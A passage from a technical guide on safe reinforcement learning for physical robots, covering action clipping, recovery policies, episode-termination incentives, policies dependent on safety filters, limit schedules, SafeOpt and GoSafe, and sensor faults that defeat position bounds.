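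A mean can drift this far above the cap if a strong push earns more reward at some stage of training. Commands below the cap then earn less than the rest, so the algorithm raises the mean until almost no commands fall below the cap. At that point all commands earn the same on average, so the rewards no longer favor raising or lowering the mean. If a gentler push later becomes the better choice, the robot has almost no chance of discovering this.

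Schenke and Bukarov guarded against this on the Lucas-Nülle cart with a penalty on commands beyond the speed limit. When the commanded speed v* exceeds the maximum v_max, the reward is

r = −(1 − γ)·|v*|/v_max

With their values of γ = 0.95 and v_max = 0.5 m/s, a command of 0.6 m/s earns a reward of −0.06 and a command of 1 m/s earns −0.10. Commands within the limit earn between −0.05 and +0.05, depending mostly on how upright the rod is, so they never earn less than commands beyond the limit.

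Because the penalty depends on the commanded speed rather than the cart's motion, two excessive commands that move the cart identically now earn different rewards. The algorithm can therefore increase the reward by lowering the mean. Schenke and Bukarov didn't train without the penalty for comparison. The reward on the Virginia Tech rig had no such penalty.

Even when the tanh function squeezes commands into range, as in Soft Actor-Critic, the policy can still issue nearly all of them close to full effort. If the network's output before the tanh has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 99% of the commands exceed 98% of full effort. Soft Actor-Critic counteracts this by also rewarding the policy for keeping its commands varied.

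Milder saturation distorts exploration without ending it. With a mean of 0.6 A and the same spread, 31% of the commands exceed the cap and become exactly 0.75 A, so the robot tries the action at the edge of the allowed range far more often than any one action inside it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect in any safeguard that executes the nearest allowed command, as *OptLayer* does.

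Replacing each unsafe command with a random safe one avoids this build-up, but the robot then spends less time on the actions its policy prefers. Kiemel and Kröger's method of rescaling every command into the safe range also avoids it, because different commands still produce different motions.

### Which action should the algorithm record?

After each step, the program records what the robot observed, which action it took, what reward it received and what it observed next. When a safeguard has changed the command, the program could record either the original command or the changed one as the action.

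Suppose the arm on the Virginia Tech rig is at 0.26 rad, just outside the learning boundary. The policy commands 0.5 A outwards, but the recovery command is 0.5 A inwards, and the arm moves back to 0.255 rad.

| Recorded action | What the record implies | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded: 0.5 A outwards | Pushing outwards moves the arm inwards | True only while the safeguard is on |
| Executed: 0.5 A inwards | Pushing inwards moves the arm inwards | The policy didn't choose this action |

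The better choice depends on the algorithm. An *off-policy* algorithm, such as Soft Actor-Critic, can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose. It trains a *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise the critic links results to actions the robot never took.

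An *on-policy* algorithm, such as PPO, learns only from actions chosen by its current policy. PPO compares how likely a recorded action is under the updated policy and under the old one, which makes sense only if the old policy chose that action. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, therefore say that on-policy algorithms must record the action the policy commanded. The policy then learns how the robot and its safeguard respond together.

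Recording only the executed action has a drawback even for an off-policy algorithm. The critic gets no data about the commands that the safeguard rejected, so its estimates for them are guesses. If a guess is too high, the policy keeps issuing the same bad command and the safeguard keeps replacing it.

One solution is to record both the rejected command and the executed action. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the program makes one record of the rejected command with a large negative reward and another of the executed action with its real result. The method in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both actions, trains the critic on the executed one and penalises the policy for commands that the safeguard would have to change. It also passes the policy's next command through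 the safeguard before the critic estimates the value of the next step, so the estimate is for an action the robot could actually take.

A recovery that lasts many steps also makes the records of commanded actions inconsistent if the observation doesn't show that a recovery is under way. Suppose the Lucas-Nülle cart is 0.1 m from the centre and the policy commands it to move outwards. Normally the cart moves outwards, but during a recovery it moves inwards. An engineer can add the recovery status to the observation or leave the recovery steps out of the policy's update.

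### A gradient without the recovery steps

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, show how an on-policy algorithm can leave these steps out without introducing a bias. PPO estimates a *gradient*, which shows how small changes to the policy's weights would change the expected total reward. For this it needs the probability of each episode, which is a product of the probabilities of all its actions and movements. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

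log p = Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log π_rec(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

The first sum covers the steps on which the learning policy π chose the action. The second covers the steps on which the recovery policy π_rec chose it. The third describes how the robot moves in response. Changing the learning policy's weights alters only the first sum, so the gradient is

∇J = E[(Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ))·R]

where the sum runs only over the learning policy's own steps. R is the reward for the whole episode, including the recoveries. The learning policy gets no credit or blame for the recovery actions themselves, but what happened during a recovery still counts towards the choices that led to it. If the policy swings an arm out too fast and the recovery wastes 50 steps, the lost reward counts against the swing.

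*Importance sampling*, the usual way to learn from another policy's actions, weights each action by the ratio of the learning policy's probability of choosing it to the other policy's. This ratio is undefined when the recovery policy always gives the same command in a given situation, such as a constant current, because the learning policy spreads its probability over a range of currents. When the recovery policy was random, the ratio was defined, but the variance of the resulting gradient was up to 13 orders of magnitude higher.

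SafeExplorer also trains the policy to imitate recovery actions, but only those from successful recoveries. It widens the learning boundary during training, and it calculates the value of a recovery from the actual outcome instead of relying on the critic. Daneshmand and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots with ten training runs each. The last column of the table also counts falls that occurred while the recovery policy was learning.

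| Simulated robot | Average falls with PPO and no recovery policy | Average falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction including the recovery policy's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane | 3,899 | 15 | 21 times |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 37,600 | 866 | 2 times |
| Unitree Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 2.8 times |

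Several training runs can share one recovery policy, which would improve the figures in the last column. The corrected gradient wasn't enough on its own. On HalfCheetah, the variant with only this change earned the lowest reward. On Ant, where the recovery policy failed in 9 to 30% of replayed recoveries, imitating the successful recoveries made the biggest difference.

The team also adapted two earlier methods to PPO: Recovery RL and the trigger-set method from the A1 experiments. Both adaptations recorded the commanded action during recoveries. On Ant, they resulted in about 52,000 and 55,000 falls, more than PPO with no recovery policy. An unreliable recovery policy can evidently cause more falls than it prevents if the algorithm learns from its actions incorrectly.

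These runs took 8 or 16 million steps, equivalent to 22 or 44 hours at 100 commands a second. The team presents SafeExplorer as a way to estimate the gradient better and doesn't claim to have shown that it is practical on hardware.

### When it pays to trigger a stop

An episode earns nothing after it ends. If the rewards are negative, ending it early saves the policy from further losses.

The reward on the Virginia Tech rig was never above zero. A steady error of 40 N gives a reward of −0.0016 per step, so a one-minute episode of 6,000 steps adds up to −9.6. If reaching the stop limit ended the episode and the next one began automatically, a policy that drove the arm to the limit in two seconds, with the same error on the way, would score −0.32. Because that score is higher, the algorithm would reinforce the motion that the stop limit should prevent. On the actual rig, a stop would have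 halted the training altogether.

Discounting reduces the policy's incentive to stop early but doesn't remove it. If the average penalty per step is c, the total discounted penalty for continuing indefinitely is c/(1 − γ), so the penalty for stopping has to be larger than that. With γ = 0.99, it has to be more than 100 times the average penalty per step.

Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) warn about this problem in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy in simulation to keep Atalante upright after a push. Atalante is a motorised exoskeleton that supports the legs of people with disabilities. An episode ended if the pelvis dropped below 30 cm, the feet came within 2 cm of each other, or a joint hit its end stop at 0.6 rad/s or more. They allowed slower contact with an end stop because forbidding it would have left the robot less room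 to regain its balance.

Stops that end a training episode make a policy cautious if every reward is positive, because a stop takes away all the reward it could still have received. Duburcq and colleagues write that the policy otherwise tends to learn to end episodes early. They add that stops during training don't replace strict safety limits when the robot is in use.

An engineer can make most rewards positive by adding a constant to each one. On the Virginia Tech rig, adding 0.01 would make the reward positive whenever the error was below 100 N. But a large constant can distort the task in another way. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) describe a simulated robot that stayed in place and collected its bonus for not falling.

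Their main concern is episodes that end for reasons unrelated to the task. In a *terminal state*, such as after a fall, no further reward is possible. An *interrupted episode* could have continued, but something external ended it, such as a time limit. The critic should learn a different target value y in each case:

y = r in a terminal state

y = r + γV(s′) otherwise

Here r is the last reward, and V(s′) is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come from the new situation s′. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it walks, and γ is 0.99. Walking steadily is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If a time limit interrupts the robot and the program records a terminal state, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100, although the robot was walking as well as before.

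A simulated one-legged robot trained with the correct targets in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Making this distinction is still standard practice for off-policy algorithms, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

An unattended robot's program therefore needs to log why each episode ended. The following is a sensible way to treat the common cases.

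| What happened | How to record it |
|---|---|
| The robot fell or exceeded a force limit because of its own commands | Terminal state |
| Time ran out, or someone paused the robot remotely | Interrupted episode |
| A sensor or network connection failed | Interrupted episode, without the faulty readings |
| A recovery command took over and later returned control | The episode continues |

A policy can also learn to avoid violations without any physical stop. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* multiplies γ by

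α = exp(−λc)

where c is the size of the violation and λ sets how severely it counts. If λc is 0.5, α is 0.61, so all later rewards count for 39% less. To the algorithm, this is like a 39% chance that the episode ended there, but the robot keeps moving. This could be useful where a real stop would need a person to restart the robot. The later rewards again have to be positive, because shrinking future losses would make violations attractive.

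### Policies that depend on their safeguards

Schenke and Bukarov recorded one of their trained policies swinging the rod upright in about 6.5 seconds. About one second in, the cart came too close to the end of the rail, and the safeguard drove it back towards the centre at full speed. The policy used this movement to help swing up the rod.

The policy could have commanded the same speed itself. But the return lasts about 17 steps, and during training the exploration noise disturbed the policy's commands and not the safeguard's. The safeguard may therefore have been the more dependable way to produce a long, steady push, and the reward didn't discourage using it. Schenke and Bukarov don't expect this policy to work without the safeguard. They suggest penalising each activation but didn't test this.

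Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that a policy's dependence on its safeguard isn't a problem if the safeguard always stays on. During unattended training, however, the robot enters the zone between the learning boundary and the stop limit each time the safeguard activates. If the recovery command acts late or fails, the stop limit ends the night's training. A dependent policy may also fail if someone moves the boundary or runs it on a machine with different safeguards.

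Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect of a penalty on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. Their safeguard was a *safety filter*, which predicts the drone's motion and makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the drone within its limits. They subtracted a penalty from the reward at each step:

r′ = r − w·|a − u|²

Here a is the commanded action, u is the executed action, and w is the penalty's weight. Five policies were trained for each setting and flown with and without the filter. The maximum score was 250.

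| Training | Average score with the filter | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, w = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the policies were almost useless without the filter. At w = 10, the average score was the same with or without the filter, but scores varied more than three times as much without it. At w = 100, the penalty began to reduce performance.

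Every version broke the limits once the filter was off. This was partly because the figure of eight extended slightly beyond the area where the drone was allowed to fly, so following it closely meant pushing against the limits. A higher penalty also made the drone's commands smoother, because the policy conflicted with the filter less often.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to make the filter unnecessary after training. Their filter uses a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the limit. If h is the distance to an obstacle, the filter allows the robot to approach at a speed of at most

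v_max = k·h

With k = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from 50 cm away, but only at up to 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away. During training, the filter corrects any faster approach, and a penalty grows with both the excess speed and the size of the correction.

They tested four training methods on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Each figure comes from 1,000 random layouts.

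| Training | Success with the filter on afterwards | Success with no filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

After the filter was removed, a policy trained with the filter but no penalty performed worse than one trained with no protection. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the filter to the penalty raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within chance variation for 1,000 tests. When the team added random disturbances to the motion, the gap grew to about 4 points, with 91.7% success using both and 87.6% using the penalty alone.

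The filter was still useful with the combined method, as removing it raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. Yang, Werner and colleagues also trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs up to 30 cm high without a filter. They don't report how many trials succeeded or failed, and all the training took place in simulation.

During training on hardware, the filter protects the robot while its policy is still poor, which a penalty can't do. The penalty makes the policy less dependent on the filter. In tests on a pendulum and a drone, Krasowski and colleagues found that penalising interventions also improved training. But a penalty lowers the reward, and if it turns most rewards negative, triggering a stop can again lead to a higher total reward than continuing. The penalty's weight therefore has to suit the rest of the reward.

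Another way to reduce dependence on the recovery policy is to imitate successful recoveries, as SafeExplorer does. Its trained Ant policies fell about 90 times in the final tests with the recovery policy switched off, compared with 939 times for ordinary PPO. The simulated Go1 depended more on its recovery policy, which still controlled about 5% of the steps at the end of training, and the robot earned less reward without it.

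An engineer can log how often a safeguard acts, but the policy may depend on a safeguard that rarely does. On the Lucas-Nülle machine, the safeguard was in control for about 5% of the recorded swing-up, yet the policy used that brief push to get the rod upright. An engineer can test for dependence more directly by switching the safeguard off, preferably in simulation or with someone standing at the emergency switch.

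## What can a robot not learn inside its safety limits?

A torque limit prevents the robot from trying stronger commands, so the algorithm has no data about their effects. A position bound keeps the robot out of some situations, so the policy never practises in them. An engineer can fill both gaps later by loosening the limits and training further. Limits can also make the goal physically unreachable. In that case, no amount of training under them will help, and the failure may look like the result of a badly chosen learning rate.

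### Why a torque limit also limits speed

Suppose a motor swings a joint from side to side in a horizontal plane, so gravity has no effect, and friction is negligible. The joint's angle follows

θ(t) = A·sin(2πft)

where A is the amplitude of the swing and f is the number of full swings per second. The joint's acceleration is the second derivative of this, which peaks at A·(2πf)². Torque equals acceleration times the joint's moment of inertia J, so the motor must supply a peak torque of

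τ_peak = J·A·(2πf)²

If the torque limit is τ_max, the highest possible frequency is

f_max = (1/2π)·√(τ_max/(J·A))

With J = 0.5 kg·m², an amplitude of 0.5 rad (29°) and a torque limit of 10 N·m, the joint can swing at most 1.0 times per second. Halving the limit divides the frequency by √2, to 0.71 swings per second. Doubling the frequency takes four times the torque, which produces 16 times the heat in the motor.

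A better policy can't get around this. The fastest way to swing through the same angle is to always push towards the centre at full torque, reversing the push as the joint passes it. That raises the frequency by only 11%.

The overnight rig at Virginia Tech trained only on force patterns between 0.05 and 0.35 Hz, which Sambhus and colleagues attribute to the cap on electric current. The formula shows why a lower cap generally means slower motion, but it can't predict the 0.35 Hz limit, because the rig also has gravity, friction and a spring, and its task was to follow a force rather than swing through a set angle. For example, gravity makes a frictionless pendulum with a 0.3 m arm swing at about 0.9 Hz, so a motor needs very little torque to keep it moving near that frequency. The trained policy could also follow a 0.5 Hz wave, so 0.35 Hz wasn't a sharp cut-off, but the team writes that higher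 frequencies would need a higher cap.

Sambhus and colleagues capped the motor current at 0.75 A, about a fifth of what the motor could carry, because a higher cap would have worsened the vibration from the untrained policy's random commands. The largest possible jump between two commands is 1.5 A with this cap, but it would be 6 A with a cap of 3 A. They had to set the cap for the random policy at the start, the worst of the run, and it also restricted every later policy.

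### Situations the policy never practises

On the same rig, the recovery current replaced the policy's commands beyond 14° from the bottom of the swing, so the policy was never trained on the effects of its own commands at 16°. Its network still outputs a command at that angle, but that command is a guess extrapolated from what worked closer to the bottom.

This does no harm as long as the task stays within 14°. It becomes a problem if an engineer widens the boundary or removes the safeguard, or if a shove pushes the arm past the boundary. Legged robots are more at risk. On Google's A1, the recovery controller took over at a tilt of 15°, so the learning policy never practised recovering from a tilt of 20°.

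Daneshmand and colleagues derived a limit on how much this can matter:

|J − J_mix| ≤ 2·r_max·β/(1 − γ)²

J is the total reward the policy would earn on its own, and J_mix is what it earns with the recovery policy switched on. r_max is the largest possible reward per step. β is the share of time the policy would spend outside the safe region if nothing stopped it, weighted toward earlier steps.

The formula gives only a weak guarantee in practice. With γ = 0.99, neither total can exceed 100·r_max, so the two can't differ by more than 200·r_max. The right-hand side is 20,000·r_max·β, which is below that limit only if β is below 1%. Nobody can measure β during training either, because the recovery policy takes over every time the robot leaves the region. The formula does show that the gap must approach zero as β does, which is one reason to enlarge the safe region as the policy improves.

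### Two sensible limits that rule out a task

For example, a motor might have to swing a pendulum from hanging straight down to standing upright. Holding the arm at an angle θ from the bottom takes a torque of m·g·L·sin θ, where m is the weight's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and L is the arm's length. The required torque is highest, at m·g·L, when the arm is horizontal. In this example, the torque limit is half of that.

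The motor can then hold the arm at any angle up to 30°, where sin θ is one half, or above 150°, where gravity's leverage is just as small. Between 30° and 150°, gravity is stronger than the motor, so the arm can cross this range only if it is already moving fast enough.

If the motor pushes at full torque from the bottom, it adds energy equal to its torque times the angle. The arm stops where that energy equals the energy needed to lift the weight:

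½θ = 1 − cos θ

The solution is about 1.11 rad, or 64°. To get higher, the arm has to swing the other way first. If it starts from rest at an angle φ on the left, the motor can push through a longer arc and gravity helps on the way down. The arm then rises on the right until

½(φ + θ) = cos φ − cos θ

If the motor first pushes the arm to 64° on the left and then pushes it back, this equation has no solution, which means the arm goes over the top.

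Suppose a shelf stands to the left of the pendulum, and an engineer adds a position bound on that side. The table shows how high the arm can swing on the right, ignoring friction.

| Torque limit | Furthest allowed swing to the left | Highest angle on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Half of m·g·L | 0° | 64° |
| Half of m·g·L | 15° | 84° |
| Half of m·g·L | 30° | 112° |
| Half of m·g·L | 39° | 180° (upright) |
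| All of m·g·L | 0° | 180° (upright) |

If the arm can swing no more than 30° to the left, its weak motor can't get it to the top however many times it swings, because every swing to the right has to start within 30° of the bottom. The bound and the weak motor are each reasonable on their own. The arm could reach the top if the bound were removed, or if the motor were strong enough to lift it without swinging left first.

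A policy trained under both limits would improve for a while and then stop at 112°. An engineer who didn't know why could waste several nights adjusting the learning algorithm. Moving the bound out by 9° or raising the torque limit by 11% would make the task possible. Before training, it is therefore worth checking by calculation or in a simulator that some motion within the limits can complete the task.

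### Widening the range as evidence comes in

Engineers choose limits like these before training, when they know little about the robot's behaviour. Some algorithms instead start from a small range of settings believed to be safe and widen it using measurements. One of them, SafeOpt, was published in 2015 and works on policies that have only a few adjustable numbers. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) describes and extends SafeOpt.

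The engineer provides at least one setting that is safe, even if it performs badly. After each trial, the program records how well the robot did and its safety margin, such as the smallest distance between a joint and its limit during the trial. A statistical model called a *Gaussian process* then estimates the margin for settings the robot hasn't tried, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate. A new setting a′ counts as safe if some setting a that is already in the safe range satisfies

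l(a) − L·|a′ − a| ≥ 0

Here l(a) is the lower end of the estimated range for the margin at setting a, and L is the maximum rate at which the margin can change between settings.

Suppose a controller gain of 2.0 leaves a margin of at least 6°, and the margin changes by at most 20° per unit of gain. Gains up to 2.3 are then safe to try. If a trial at 2.3 leaves a margin of 4°, the safe range extends to 2.5. Some trials extend the range in this way, and others test settings inside it to find the best one.

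SafeOpt takes smaller steps as the margin shrinks. If every gain between 2.6 and 3.0 would drive the joint into its limit, SafeOpt can never expand the safe range past 2.6, even if a gain of 3.2 is safe and works better. It can find the best setting only within the unbroken range of safe settings around its starting point. Its safety guarantee also holds only with high probability, and only if the engineer's assumptions about how the margin varies are right.

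### Crossing an unsafe gap

SafeOpt has to stay on one side of the gap because it assumes a trial can't be interrupted. But a dangerous setting usually takes some time to cause damage, so a program can watch the robot and interrupt the trial before that happens. GoSafe does this, which lets it try settings on the far side of the gap.

The program begins with SafeOpt. It then starts the robot from many different positions and speeds, using settings from the safe range, to find the states from which a safe policy can keep the robot within its limits. Next, it tries settings from the whole range, including ones that might be unsafe. If the robot comes close to the edge of the states it can recover from, the program switches to a backup policy that has proved safe from there. If a trial finishes without a switch, its setting becomes the starting point for SafeOpt in a new area. An interrupted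 setting may still be good, so the program can try it again once it finds more states from which the robot can recover.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely from the arm's end. The algorithm adjusted two gains of a controller that had to balance the pole upright. The arm and the pole had to stay within 90° of their target positions. The algorithm used 20 trials for SafeOpt and 100 to learn where it could recover, then searched the whole range. It had to interrupt most trials in that search, but it found a second safe area with a slightly better setting than the best in the first. They ran the whole procedure several times, and the pole never fell.

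On the same pendulum, a method that tolerates failures found a similarly good setting after only 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe therefore used many more trials to avoid failures that did little harm. On a fragile robot with nobody present, a single failure could be worse than running more than a hundred extra trials.

GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best setting only if the robot's whole motion under that setting stays among states from which the program can learn to recover. If the best motion passes through a state where no known backup works, the program will interrupt it every time. The method also becomes impractical with many adjustable numbers. The Furuta controller had two to learn, whereas the policy network on the overnight rig has about 68,000.

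### Checking a policy against many models

More recent methods can train neural networks while widening the range of allowed behaviour. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by learning a model of how the robot moves. Early on, many different models fit the data, so the program draws a set of them and tests each new policy in all of them. The robot may run the policy only if

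J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every model f_m

J_c is the expected total cost of an episode when the policy π controls a robot that behaves like model f_m. The cost might measure collisions. d is the highest acceptable cost, and Δ is an extra margin, added because none of the models is exactly right.

Suppose a car has to drive around a stack of tyres. If nine models predict that it will clear them and one predicts a crash, the program rejects the policy, even though the average prediction might look acceptable. As the car collects data, the models' predictions move closer together, and the program can allow faster or tighter driving without the engineer changing any limit.

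The program must also explore, because a policy that only repeats familiar behavior produces no new data. Vignola and colleagues therefore require each policy to pass through situations where the model is uncertain enough. Often the policy with the highest expected reward already meets this requirement. Training ends when no safe policy can meet it, because the robot then has little left to learn safely.

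In simulation, the method learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart without breaking its cost limit during training. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit on both tasks. The team then used neural networks in place of Gaussian processes to train a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second. Over three runs, the car drove better than with its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. Collisions had a higher cost with the version that used only the average.

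The car started with a policy obtained from recordings of earlier drives, because the method needs at least one policy that is safe under every plausible model. Like SafeOpt, the method guarantees near-optimal results only among policies that the robot can reach through small, safe changes, so an unsafe gap can still keep it from reaching a better policy. A smaller safety margin sometimes closes such a gap by joining two safe areas. The mathematical guarantee applies to the Gaussian-process version and to the average cost of an episode, so a single episode can exceed the limit. The main obstacle to unattended training is that the method assumes separate episodes, which in practice means that someone has to reset the robot by hand.

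### Loosening limits on a real robot

A simpler approach is to change the limits on a schedule. Sambhus and colleagues propose starting with a low current cap and slow, weak force patterns, then gradually raising the cap and making the patterns faster and stronger as the policy improves. They didn't test this, but another team reported similar results with a legged robot the same year.

In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) trained a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, to walk as fast as possible. The policy sets a target angle for each joint 20 times a second. With the full range of angles available, the untrained robot moved so violently that the team couldn't collect even a little data. Narrow limits make learning much easier. If each of the 12 joints may use a third of its range, only about one in 500,000 of the possible combinations of angles remains.

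However, a fixed narrow range also limits how well the robot can eventually walk, so Smith and colleagues start with a narrow range and widen it slightly at every step. A second network learns to predict how the robot will move. If a prediction is too far off, the robot is probably in an unfamiliar situation, so the program shrinks the range by 10%.

In about 80 minutes of training on flat ground, the robot reached 0.62 m/s with growing limits and 0.44 m/s with fixed ones. With fixed limits, it improved faster at first but soon stopped improving. It dragged and slid its feet, while with growing limits it learned to step with its front legs and push off with its back legs. A simulated robot with fixed limits also levelled off, at about 0.5 m/s, while one with the full range eventually went much faster. This suggests that the limits, rather than some difficulty with training on hardware, held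 the robot back.

The policy trained with growing limits also crossed a slippery ramp and a patch of grass about twice as fast as the other policy, and a foam mattress almost four times as fast. It did worse when the team locked one of the robot's joints, but a few more minutes of training largely made up for that.

The growing limits are only penalties in the learning algorithm. When the algorithm updates the policy, it subtracts

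10·Σ max(0, |aᵢ| − ε)

from the estimated reward, where aᵢ is the command to joint i and ε is the current limit. If the limit is 0.3 and the policy commands 0.5 for one joint, the penalty is 2, but the joint still moves to 0.5. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper safety mechanism. It makes falls rarer without ruling them out, which is acceptable for a small robot but might not be for a large one.

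A simulated robot fell more often when the team enforced the same growing limits by clipping commands. They don't explain why, but possibly it was because many commands ended up exactly at the limit. The robot also fell too often for practical use on hardware when the limits widened at a constant rate, without a check on predictions. But this check can only detect a wrong prediction after the robot has moved, so it can't prevent the first accident. An unattended robot would still need fixed limits outside the growing ones.

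Partway through training, the team also replaced the networks with untrained ones but kept the recorded data, because networks trained heavily on early data can lose the ability to learn from new data. The program then narrowed the range again. This is a sensible precaution on any robot, since the new network is as untrained as the first one was at the start.

Daneshmand and colleagues' SafeExplorer moves its learning boundary outwards by the same amount after every update, though so far only in simulation. The simulated four-legged Ant earned more reward with this steady schedule than with a boundary that stayed fixed, moved in jumps, or moved quickly at first and then slowly.

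### Tightening limits in a simulator

The opposite schedule, in which limits start wide and become stricter as the policy improves, can also work. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23.5 kg bicycle robot trained this way, entirely in simulation. The robot can balance on one wheel, turn front flips and jump onto a table 1 m high. A training episode ends at once if a wheel lands too fast, a joint reaches the end of its range, or a motor or the whole robot exceeds its torque or power limit.

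The team uses wide limits because strict ones could stall the learning. An untrained policy lands badly on almost every jump. If each bad landing ended the episode, the robot would rarely experience what comes after a jump and would have little to learn from. Because the rewards are mostly positive, a policy could even learn to stay on the ground to collect more reward. With wide limits, the policy first learns to jump somehow and then to land gently enough for the real machine.

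The real robot later jumped onto the table in all 15 attempts in one test. This shows that the final policies worked, but Bokser and colleagues don't report what happens if the limits are strict from the start, so it is unclear how much the schedule contributed.

### Why the cost of a failure decides the direction

A policy fails most often early in training, and on hardware each failure takes up time, damages parts or both. Smith and colleagues estimate that their Go1 robot needs 5 to 10 seconds to recover from a fall, in addition to any physical damage. In simulated tests by Daneshmand and colleagues, one training method led to about 37,600 falls. A real robot that took as long to get up as the Go1 would spend 52 to 104 hours recovering from them. If a person had to pick it up, the first fall would end an unattended overnight run. Safety limits on hardware therefore have to be tightest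 at the start of training, when the policy is worst.

In a simulator, a fall wastes only the computing time needed to restart. The main danger early on is that the policy never finds a way to do the task, so it makes sense to begin with wide limits. They have to be strict by the end, because only the finished policy will run on the real robot. A team that trains in simulation and then on hardware could tighten the limits in simulation, start on hardware with narrow limits, and then loosen them, since the simulator's errors make the policy less reliable at first.

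On an unattended robot, the decision to loosen a safety limit should depend on results as well as elapsed time. In some of the Virginia Tech runs, the policy got worse for more than six hours. A timer would have kept raising the current cap during those hours, giving the worsening policy more power. A safer program would raise the cap only after the error has stayed low for a set number of episodes, and lower it again if the error rises.

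The stop limits should stay where they are, because they depend on what the hardware can withstand, not on how good the policy is. Fixed stop limits restrict how far the learning boundary can move. On the overnight rig, moving the boundary from 0.25 to 0.30 rad would halve its distance to the stop limit. Gravity alone could then turn the arm back before the stop limit only if the arm crossed the boundary at less than about 1.0 rad/s, instead of 1.4. A higher current cap would let the arm reach higher speeds, so an engineer who raises the cap while moving the boundary needs to recheck the stopping distance after each change.

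## Which failures get past the safeguards?

The position bounds on Virginia Tech's overnight rig could not detect a fault in the encoder that both bounds relied on. The encoder measured the arm's angle, but vibration often made it slip, so its readings no longer matched the arm's true position. Sambhus and colleagues saw it drift by up to 0.1 rad (6°) during a training run, which is the full distance between the learning boundary at 0.25 rad and the stop limit at 0.35 rad.

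If the encoder reads 0.1 rad too low, the recovery command begins when the arm is actually at 0.35 rad, where the motor should already have shut off, and the motor shuts off only at 0.45 rad (26°). On the other side of the swing, both bounds move inwards by 0.1 rad. The distance between the bounds doesn't change, so the recovery command has as much room to work as before. But on the side where the bounds move outwards, the motor shuts off 0.1 rad closer to whatever the arm would hit.

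### One fault, several failed safeguards

A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in 100 dangerous situations, both fail once in 10,000. If one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables both, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

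On the overnight rig, the encoder may slip when the bounds are most needed, because an untrained policy shakes the rig the most and is also the most likely to drive the arm to its bounds.

Four of the rig's six safeguards didn't need the encoder: the supply limit, emergency switch, video feed and remote shutoff. Neither did the force part of the stop limits, because a separate sensor measured force. But the switch, video and shutoff all needed a person. The force and current limits could act without one, but they don't keep an arm within its range, and the force limit would probably have reacted only after the arm had hit something.

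The rig had a second encoder on the motor, which the policy didn't use. A program could compare the movements of the motor and the arm, and stop the rig if they differ by more than the spring's bending can explain. A slipping belt would also trigger this check, but the rig should stop for that too. Alternatively, a mechanical switch could cut the power when the arm touches it.

### Good performance can hide a fault

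The policies trained with a slipping encoder became as good as those trained with little slip. The reward depended only on force, and the force sensor still worked, so the algorithm could adapt the policy to the wrong angles. Sambhus and colleagues see this as an advantage of learning, because the same error would probably destabilize a conventional controller that uses all the measurements. When they recalibrated the encoder, a policy needed about 900 minutes of further training to reach its best average reward, roughly 65% of the time needed from scratch, so it had evidently adapted to the offset.

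This is a safety problem because the rewards did not show that both position bounds had moved. The arm also never triggered a stop limit, but for position this means only that the encoder never reported more than 0.35 rad. With the largest slip, the arm could have reached almost 0.45 rad without a stop.

The soft robot that Avtges and colleagues damaged with bolt cutters learned nearly as well as an intact one, so an engineer needs hardware checks that don't depend on the reward. For example, a program could pause training every hour and repeat the same slow test motion. If the motion needs more current than it did on the first day, or ends in a different place, something has changed. On a pendulum, the program could also let the arm hang and check that the encoder reads roughly zero.

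### What fixed limits cannot detect

A fixed limit compares a single measurement with a set number at one moment, so it can't detect damage that builds up over many harmless-looking movements or damage that doesn't affect the measurement.

Wear is the most obvious failure that gets past the safeguards. Ordinary steps wore holes in the feet of Lupu and colleagues' walking robot. A limit on force or position can't prevent this unless it is so strict that the robot can't walk.

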